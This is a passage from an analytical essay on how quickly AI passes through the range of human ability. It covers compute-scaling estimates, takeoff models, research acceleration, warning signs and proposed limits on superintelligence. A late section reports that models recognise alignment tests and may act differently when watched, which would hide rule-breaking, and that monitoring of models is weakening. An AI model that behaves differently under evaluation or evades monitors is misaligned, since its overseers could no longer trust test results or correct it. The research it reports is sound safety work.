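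The results of 2026 weaken this explanation but don't refute it. ARC-AGI's puzzles are designed to test reasoning that stored knowledge can't replace, and models now score over 90% on them. A model that settles an old conjecture must also do more than remember. But neither result shows how much practice the models needed first, and by the commenter's definition, a model that needs a million examples to learn what a person learns from ten is still not very intelligent.

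### A steady climb with computing power

Greenblatt's own explanation needs no special theory of the human range. Measures of performance rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, provided developers use that power well:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Each tenfold increase adds b points, whether the model is below, within or above the human range. If computing power grows by a factor g each year, performance rises by b × log₁₀(g) points a year, and the time to cross a range W points wide is

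crossing time = W ÷ (b × log₁₀(g))

Nothing in the formula changes the pace at human level. A third participant thought Greenblatt and Ruthenis might agree about how training works and differ only in the time span they had in mind, since any growth looks gradual over a short enough period.

Chess supports Greenblatt, since programs improved at almost the same pace before and after they passed the best humans. Language models fit a straight line less well, because their task horizons grew faster after o1, and METR found a similar acceleration inside Anthropic around October 2025. Faster growth in computing power or better algorithms could explain this acceleration, but a theory that is adjusted this way after every surprise doesn't predict much. A commenter who defended the drawing added that developers can now train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original took.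 The commenter expects that the resources behind the leading models of 2025 would be enough to train a superintelligence with the right methods.

A 2023 commenter gave a reason why human level might matter. A program's results depend on its strongest skills while it is far weaker than people, but on its weakest skills near the top. Chess programs were superhuman at short tactical sequences long before they were superhuman at chess, and well into the 1990s many strong players believed that poor strategy would keep programs from ever beating a world champion. An AI this uneven would seem to slow down as it approached the best humans. Chess is the commenter's own example, but chess ratings rose steadily, without such a slowdown. Office work is a better example, because one bad part can spoil a whole report. The commenter concluded that AI is more likely to pass through the human range suddenly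 if its mind is like ours, with similar weak points, than if it is very alien.

### A claim still waiting for its test

Ruthenis also offers a more basic defence, which is that if the algorithms inside language models differ in kind from whatever makes people intelligent, their slow climb is little evidence of how fast a truly general AI would go from a stupid person's level to a clever one's. He still expects the drawing to prove accurate when such an AI arrives. Another participant challenged people who call current models village idiots to justify the comparison with something other than test scores.

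A forum writer who shares this view thinks that language models will not reach superintelligence but some later kind of AI will. The writer expects that getting from the first useful version of that AI to superintelligence will take only dozens or hundreds of person-years of research. Another participant in the discussion calculates from the scenario *AI 2027* that reaching superintelligence might take 100 top researchers tens of thousands of years, or at least a million person-years. These estimates differ by a factor of several thousand or more, which is far too much for a disagreement about the width of the human range to explain.

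Critics reply that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. Wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin are exceptions, and nuclear chain reactions arguably are too. The critics also see no strong reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years if language models fail, given how long neuroscientists have looked for the brain's basic algorithm. One answer is that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for many people to try rival methods.

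A commenter proposed judging AI by whether it can work alone as well as the worst members of a profession. It probably can as a therapist or tutor. In many other professions it still could not in 2025, although it did most of the separate tasks better. By this standard, AI has not yet entered the human range in those jobs, so the crossing that Yudkowsky underestimated has hardly begun there.

This defence is consistent, but it ranks a system that cannot hold down a job below the village idiot, although it may prove theorems that no mathematician can. Even if general AI does arrive suddenly, people will have had more warning than Bostrom's train metaphor suggests, because they will have worked for years beside machines that match or beat them at much of what they do.

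## The human range measured in computing power

If ability rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in computing power, the width of the human range can be measured in tenfold increases, or orders of magnitude. Several forecasters have tried to estimate that width, because growth in computing power is easier to project than growth in intelligence. They start with how much people differ in ability, usually in standard deviations, and estimate how much more computing power an AI would need to improve by the same amount.

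Six standard deviations make a convenient distance. On an IQ test they run from 55 to 145, which takes in about 99.7% of people.

### Effective compute

Developers can improve a model by doing more calculations in training or by finding algorithms that get more out of each calculation. Effective compute combines the two. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, defines it for the largest training run as

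effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms in 2025 need a tenth as many calculations as those in 2020 did for the same result, each calculation in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. Gains in efficiency multiply with increases in the number of calculations, so their orders of magnitude add. If algorithms become ten times as efficient and run a hundred times as many calculations, effective compute rises by three orders of magnitude.

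The definition assumes that enough computing power could have made up for the older algorithms, which may be false for some inventions. It also doesn't show how much effective compute a given human ability corresponds to. Epoch AI calls such inputs rough proxies, and says people have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much effective compute would match the best AI researchers.

### Greenblatt's rate

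Ryan Greenblatt had defended the idea that AI ability climbs steadily with computing power. In June 2025 he estimated in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. At this rate, gaining six standard deviations takes a 100,000-fold increase. A tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast.

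Greenblatt meant his rate to apply to AI that already roughly matches the best human researchers and does all the research itself. He thought the gain was probably much smaller at AI's 2025 level of ability, so applying his rate to the whole human range may make the range look too narrow. He also expected standard deviations to overstate progress around the top humans, where he thought rank might work better. By rank, a tenfold increase moves an AI up by a factor of 20, for example from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th. In a profession of two million people, going from the edge of the top quarter to first place takes about 4.4 orders of magnitude by rank and 3.6 by standard deviations.

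His main evidence is language models' scores on exams that people also take. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by between 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT, an American college entrance test) and 1.9 (on a calculus exam), averaging 1.2 over five exams. He estimated that effective compute grew 10 to 30 times, which gives a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation in programming contests from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. Greenblatt guessed that each model had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, which gives a rate of about one standard deviation per order of magnitude. A reader objected that reinforcement learning may have been a small part of the total computing power used in training. If o3's reinforcement learning took as much computing power as its earlier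 training, the total only doubled from o1-preview to o3, and the rate would be almost seven standard deviations per order of magnitude. Greenblatt thought that counting only reinforcement learning was a mild error, since it produced most of the gains on such tasks.

Brain size also suggests a faster rate. Like Grace in her estimate for chess, Greenblatt extrapolated from the correlation between brain size and IQ, which he put at 0.3. A brain ten times as large is about 20 standard deviations larger, which would add six standard deviations of IQ. If such a brain corresponds to a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much data, computing power grows a hundredfold, and the rate is three standard deviations per tenfold increase. Greenblatt estimated a rate of two to four from AlphaGo Zero's training run. He trusted the exam results more, but he settled on a rate above one partly because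 of the other estimates.

### IQ points per order of magnitude

A 2026 forum essay estimates a much narrower human range, about two orders of magnitude of effective compute, by comparing AI benchmarks with IQ test questions. Scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude. The chance of answering a typical IQ test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The essay treats these two intervals as equivalent, so six standard deviations (90 IQ points) correspond to 1.8 orders of magnitude.

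Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year by the essay's estimate, so AI would gain about 50 IQ points a year. This is the essay's figure for the speed of Bostrom's train as it enters the station. At that speed, AI would cover the six standard deviations in under two years.

The argument is weakest where it treats a benchmark and a question as equally wide. A benchmark contains many questions of different difficulty, chosen partly to keep models from mastering it too quickly. The essay allows anything from 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude, which would make the human range 0.9 to 3.6 orders of magnitude wide.

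Its own data on models' IQ scores suggest an even wider range. On a set of unpublished questions, the best models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, six standard deviations would take 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of compute, close to Greenblatt's five. The essay discounts these scores because models are much better at some parts of the test than others, which makes the overall score rise slowly. That is a poor reason to ignore the scores, because a general AI has to get through the hard parts too.

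### Neuron counts

Another approach starts from the brain's hardware. The forum user tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, built a toy model ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude) in which differences in neuron count explain all differences in intelligence:

1. Neuron counts in the human cortex have a standard deviation of 10% to 17%. The model uses 17%.
2. Differences in brain volume, which stand in for neuron counts, explain 5% to 15% of the variation in test scores. The model uses 5%.
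3. For neuron counts to explain everything, their spread would have to be √(1/0.05) = 4.47 times as large, or 76%.
4. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, with 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the ordinary number of "effective neurons".
5. A language model with six times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs about 36 times the computing power to train well, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

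This covers only the distance from the median person to the top. The model fails below the median because it implies that anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below average (about 9% of people) has a negative number of effective neurons.

A commenter pointed out that the answer depends on whether the causes of intelligence add or multiply. A strong point can make up for a weak one if they add, but one serious fault ruins the whole if they multiply. If they multiply and the starting figures stay the same, each standard deviation roughly doubles the effective neuron count, the top person has about 96 times the ordinary number, and the distance grows from 1.5 orders of magnitude to four. tickybob preferred addition because test scores form a bell curve, but test makers design their tests to produce that curve.

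Another commenter objected to counting neurons at all. Training takes a language model's ability from nothing to very high without changing its number of parameters. In people, the connections between neurons may likewise matter much more than the number of neurons.

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) explains why the hardware comparison is puzzling. In machine learning, each further drop in a model's prediction error requires multiplying its size or its data by a constant factor. Human brains differ by less than a factor of two in size, so people should be almost equally intelligent, and they don't seem to be. The post gives four possible explanations:

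- Near human level, a tiny improvement in prediction may make a great many more tasks solvable.
- People may really differ very little, and notice the differences because they choose tests on which scores vary.
- Harmful mutations may add noise to the brain's signals, which would spoil long chains of reasoning much more than recognizing objects.
- Brains may differ in fine wiring, so that some get more from the same number of neurons.

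The post favours a mixture of the first and third explanations, with a little of the second. If many tasks become solvable at once, a small increase in computing power could carry an AI across the human range. If mutations cause most of the differences between people, they are not differences in computing power, and converting them into computing power has little meaning.

### Human differences in two takeoff models

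Davidson's model estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. The estimate depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first, and Davidson uses human variation as one of several pieces of evidence about that difference.

He estimates from data on brain size that a brain 10% larger adds about 5 IQ points. He then makes what he calls a heroic extrapolation that a brain ten times as large adds about 120, which seems enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. That would take 100 times as much training compute if data has to grow with the brain, and 10 times as much if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten argues similarly that people of low intelligence can do perhaps 20% of jobs, and that their brains differ from the cleverest people's by much less than a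 factor of ten. But AI could already write essays that those people couldn't, so it might reach the 20% mark with abilities quite unlike theirs.

For this reason, Davidson gives the biological figure limited weight. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be needed, for a total of five orders of magnitude. His overall estimate is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. With his best-guess settings, the transition takes about five years, and the median over many simulations is about three.

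The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses human differences to estimate how quickly AI will improve at research. Its model measures "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. For an AI s standard deviations above the median,

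research taste = 3.7^(s/3.1)

The group based its estimate of how fast s rises with effective compute partly on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. With its median settings, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by about 19%, or roughly 1.35 standard deviations per order of magnitude. At that rate, moving six standard deviations takes about 4.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

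In this model, the width of the human range affects the speed of research. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency improves taste by only 19% but makes further progress about 24% harder, so better taste alone can't keep research accelerating. It could if AI gained more than about 1.7 standard deviations per order of magnitude, as it does in 38% of the simulations. The brain-based estimates of three or more would be well over that threshold. But the human figures behind the model come from a survey of only a dozen people, and it is a guess that the formula still holds far above the best researcher.

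| Basis of the estimate | Distance | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on human exams and contests | six standard deviations | 5 |
| Models' IQ scores, 2024 to 2026 | six standard deviations | 4.5 to 6 |
| Research taste | six standard deviations among researchers | 4.4 |
| Sharpness of test questions | six standard deviations | 1.8 |
| Brain size and IQ | 120 IQ points (eight standard deviations) | 1 to 2 |
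| Neuron counts, causes adding | median to best of 10 billion | 1.5 |
| Neuron counts, causes multiplying | median to best of 10 billion | 4 |

Estimates of the human range based on how AI has improved cluster around five orders of magnitude of computing power, while most of those based on human brains are two or less. The first group is the better guide to language models. A later kind of AI that gained as much from extra size as brains seem to could cross the range in less than half as many orders of magnitude as language models.

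### From orders of magnitude to years

Ho and colleagues, who published a scale for comparing models in December 2025, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. At that rate, with no growth in hardware, AI would cross five orders of magnitude in 6.4 years and two in 2.6 years.

Epoch AI (2026) found that spending on computing power was also rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The table is based on the assumption that the computing power used in training grows as fast as this spending.

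| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to cross 5 orders | Time to cross 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 6 times, hardware constant | 0.78 | 6.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Algorithms 6 times, hardware 3 times | 1.26 | 4.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Algorithms 6 times, hardware 4 times | 1.38 | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Algorithms improving at ten times the usual rate, hardware constant | 7.8 | 8 months | 3 months |

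The assumption about hardware is probably too generous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that public estimates have usually been too high. Much of the money presumably pays for experiments and serving customers.

Using the narrow estimate of the human range instead of the wide one shortens the crossing by a factor of 2.5, while speeding up research tenfold shortens it by a factor of ten. So if AI makes algorithms improve more than 2.5 times as fast, that speedup affects the crossing time more than the choice between these two estimates does.

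The wider estimate agrees better with direct measurements in calendar time. Greenblatt made what he called a wild guess that each doubling of METR's time horizon is worth 0.7 standard deviations among software engineers, or 1.2 a year, which implies a doubling every seven months. At that rate, six standard deviations would take five years. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it did on average from GPT-3.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, they would take just under three years.

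A reader made a similar calculation from a virology test that human experts had also taken. The best models went from the 43rd percentile of experts in June 2023 to the 94th in April 2025, a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations a year. At that pace, a gain of six standard deviations would take almost seven years.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A tenfold acceleration throughout the human range is unlikely, because an AI that can't do research can't speed it up much. AI would cross the lower part of the range at close to the ordinary pace and accelerate near the top. Greenblatt's forecast fits this pattern. He expected about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI takes over all the research at a company, enough to add more than seven standard deviations, but that year starts when AI is already about as good as the best researchers.

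The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to extra computing power and investment in the organization.

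Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace. DeepMind's report is the stronger evidence about speed, since it describes a measured trend.

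METR's estimate for Anthropic points to a clearer speed-up, roughly a doubling within a year. If algorithms there now improve at twice the usual rate, AI would cross five orders of magnitude in 3.2 years instead of 6.4, with no growth in hardware. According to Kaplan's article, algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years, but that doesn't mean AI found the improvements.

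Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how well AI models choose experiments gives a more direct sign of acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste doubles about every 15 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The efficiency of the AI models tested doubled at about that rate until December 2025, and has since doubled every three months. If the faster rate lasted and applied to research in general, the project's median settings would greatly underestimate how quickly research taste improves. But the test was narrow, and AI models are still poor judges of research proposals.

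Forecasters were cautious before these results came in. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts hardly changed theirs.

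The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had changed his median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that research will speed up greatly even if AI never does all of it. It projects that by 2035 research output will rise 300 to 3,000 times and algorithms will become 1,000 to 100 million times as efficient. METR names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties. The low and high efficiency figures differ by five orders of magnitude, as wide as the whole human range at Greenblatt's rate.

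### Whether experiments limit the speed

Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that show whether an idea works. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. This is the main argument that acceleration will stay modest.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines the argument with a formula from economics. Here L is the amount of research labour, K is computing power, both equal to 1 today, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other:

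pace of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative and computing power stays fixed, the pace can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's, however many researchers there are. The last column of the table applies the formula to the tenfold speed-up in the example above.

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up | Extra labour needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100 times |
| −0.15 | about 100 times | about 350 times |
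| −0.2 | 32 times | about 810 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times | impossible |
| −1 | 2 times | impossible |

Economists' estimates for other industries mostly range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI cited an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which would rule out a tenfold speed-up.

The post argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while the dispute is about changes of many orders of magnitude. They measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Over longer periods economists find values closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganize their research in weeks. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

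Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models. Progress did not slow down, which weakens the sceptical objection that only such experiments count and that better algorithms do not let researchers run more of them.

One commenter criticized the formula itself. If the whole field were a single researcher who thought ten times more slowly than usual, the same reasoning, with ρ at −0.4, would imply that no number of superintelligent colleagues could make progress more than a few times faster. Yet the real field moves far faster than that one person could. The formula gives a low ceiling only if labour and computing power happen to be in balance today. The commenter thought this would be an astonishing coincidence, since computing power has grown so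 much faster than the number of researchers.

These objections make a ceiling as low as two or six times hard to believe, but they don't remove the bottleneck. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The post estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that shortages of computing power start to matter only after several orders of magnitude of progress. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could add at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year without more hardware. Five orders of magnitude is the full width of the human range at Greenblatt's rate, but the year would begin only once AI could do the researchers' work, so most of the gain would come above the human range.

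## Whether a gradual passage gives warning, and whether AI could be held at human level

Language models are taking years to pass through the range of human ability, but a slow passage does not guarantee a long warning. People are warned only if they see signs of what is coming, read them correctly and have time to act. If nobody sees the signs, or most people misread them, a passage that takes ten years instead of ten days may not help people prepare.

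Warning time runs from when enough people understand what is coming to when it is too late to act. The hypothetical cases below show how far it can differ from crossing time. In each, it is too late once AI has passed the strongest humans.

| Case | AI enters the human range | AI passes the strongest humans | People understand | Crossing time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow crossing in a laboratory that releases nothing | 2030 | 2040 | 2040 | 10 years | none |
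| Fast crossing after a long public run-up | January 2040 | April 2040 | April 2030 | 3 months | 10 years |
| Slow crossing with a jagged profile | 2030 | 2040 | 2039 | 10 years | 1 year |

No leading company is as secretive as the laboratory in the table, but all of them know more than the public does. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published charts of the company's progress that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who counts only released models can attribute the recent gains to one jump, at Claude Mythos, but that the internal models make a general acceleration hard to deny.

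Outsiders given access to an AI company can't always share what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even so, the public seems to catch up within months rather than years. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

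A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined AI passing quickly through the human range after a long build-up. Researchers might work out all the elements of general AI within a decade, until one organization happened to have the money, computers and insight to combine them. The public would have seen every element appear, but in the reader's version nobody worries because each is so limited by itself, so people get none of the ten years of warning listed in the table.

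Because AI's abilities are uneven, people can always point to whatever it still does badly. In late 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania granted, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, that those who predicted rapid improvement had been right, then asked where the economic growth and job losses were. A writer for Understanding AI contrasted a conference speaker who thinks superintelligent AI will kill everyone with sceptics who call present AI practically useless.

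### World output as a sign

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano says most of the disagreement about takeoff is over what happens before very powerful AI arrives. He expects weaker AI to have visibly transformed the world by then, and he thinks people who expect a fast takeoff do not. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

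Output that grows by 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Christiano reasons that before AI can produce 100% growth, a weaker version will produce perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

Even if he is right, growth may be a late sign. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Holding human output at 1 gives these figures:

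| Years before AI matches all human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in four years and then doubles in one year, so this economy narrowly fails Christiano's test. It passes if human output also grows by 3% a year. In both versions, growth becomes unmistakable only two or three years before AI produces as much as all of humanity.

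Measured output can also hide large changes. Suppose AI cuts prices to a tenth for half of what people buy and leaves other prices unchanged. The same income then buys 1.8 times as much. If AI cuts those prices to a ten-thousandth instead, the income buys only twice as much, because people still pay full price for the other half.

Yudkowsky rejects the view behind the test. In his debate with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He accepted that every invention has forerunners but doubted that they give useful notice. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only an hour, and that earlier nuclear systems produced little net power. Other critics of the test add that people could lose control of AI before it had much effect on the economy.

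So far the economy has shown no such sign. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had not had a large effect on output or employment by October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. This is consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. In the example above, growth is still only 2% four years before AI matches all human output, so economies on their two paths would look alike until quite late.

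### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky had set out his view of warning in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with an experiment from the 1960s. Psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when two other people, secretly working for the psychologists, sat there and ignored it. The students saw that the others were calm and decided that nothing was wrong.

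A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky, quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, explains that once an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so nobody loses face by leaving the building. He argues that no event will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so people will keep disagreeing about whether it is close, and anyone who acts early will risk looking foolish.

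He also doesn't expect experts to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor that did. These examples are hand-picked, and a commenter on MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite record, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the commenter had been alive. Experts in a field can make both mistakes, expecting success too early at first and then, after many disappointments, too late.

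*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an Olympiad gold medal as an example of a possible alarm. The medal would work as an alarm only if people agreed beforehand that AGI would soon follow. They hadn't agreed on this for chess, Go or making art, and AI passed each milestone without convincing most people that AGI was near. The same happened with the Olympiad gold in 2025, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that there is no fire alarm for AGI.

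He was less right about embarrassment. By late November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies and a British prime minister were publicly discussing how to keep control of machines smarter than people, so taking the danger seriously had become respectable. No single event caused this change, and it came late, after models had already settled famous problems in mathematics.

### What people expected

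Forecasts made while AI was in the human range show how well people anticipated its progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as their predictions for the next six months usually came true within six to eighteen months.

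| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| An unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 |

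When the AI researchers gave their answer in December 2024, models already scored about as well as an Olympiad medallist on competition problems. The researchers could see those scores, but they still predicted the milestone about 28 years too late. Todd had thought it had only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He attributes his own errors to how he read the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he could not tell whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that, on the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

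AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches the opposite verdict from a much smaller sample. Of the five most prominent public forecasts it had settled by August 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. AI had not made radiologists obsolete, and by the end of 2025 it was not writing 90% of all code, working alongside staff as an agent or surpassing every human. But prominent forecasts are often extreme, and those due by 2025 left little room for the delay of up to a year that Todd found in company leaders' predictions. Todd's comparison is the better guide to what ordinary and expert observers believed.

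People can agree about what AI does now and still disagree about what it will do next. For *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff and a sample of US adults in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The staff may be biased, since people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to work at Anthropic. But they have also seen stronger models than the public has, and in Todd's comparison the people closest to the technology had made the smallest errors.

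Much of the public does worry about AI. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 64% feared that AI would take jobs and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. But someone with these fears might support retraining schemes and still see no reason to limit AI's capabilities.

People can also read the warning signs correctly and respond in the wrong way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI ended up accelerating its development. He says their warnings gave AI companies free publicity, attracted investment and made governments want the technology for themselves. Marcus also thinks the warnings were wrong about how close AGI was, which looks harder to defend after the 2026 results in mathematics. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on that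 claim, and it fits Bostrom's expectation that AI will attract more money and researchers as it nears human level.

### Models that recognize a test

One kind of warning sign is becoming harder to read because the models are so capable. Developers test whether a model behaves as they intend by placing it in staged situations, such as one where it could break a rule unnoticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests of this kind, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

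For example, suppose a model would break rules in 10% of real situations but never when it classifies a situation as a test. If it correctly classifies 96% of tests, testers will see it break rules in only 0.4% of trials and will underestimate the real rate by a factor of 25.

A model can notice a test without changing its behavior, however. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

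OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would guess. But models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore still show which of two models is safer, even when they poorly estimate how often either will misbehave.

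Developers also watch models at work, often by having a second AI read a model's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026 the Institute predicted that this would become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If both tests and monitoring get worse as models improve, people will have the least reliable information about an AI's behaviour just as it passes the best humans.

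### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

People who see a warning still need a way to act on it. The argument for a sudden passage assumes that nobody halts development near human level. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to a halt. They want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even an AI with the right aims might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

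For the first limit, Altman and Brockman would ask whether people can still monitor what the models do. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. None of this would hold AI at human level, but development would have to stop at checkpoints beyond it.

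Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model reads a text it has not seen in training and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

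log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

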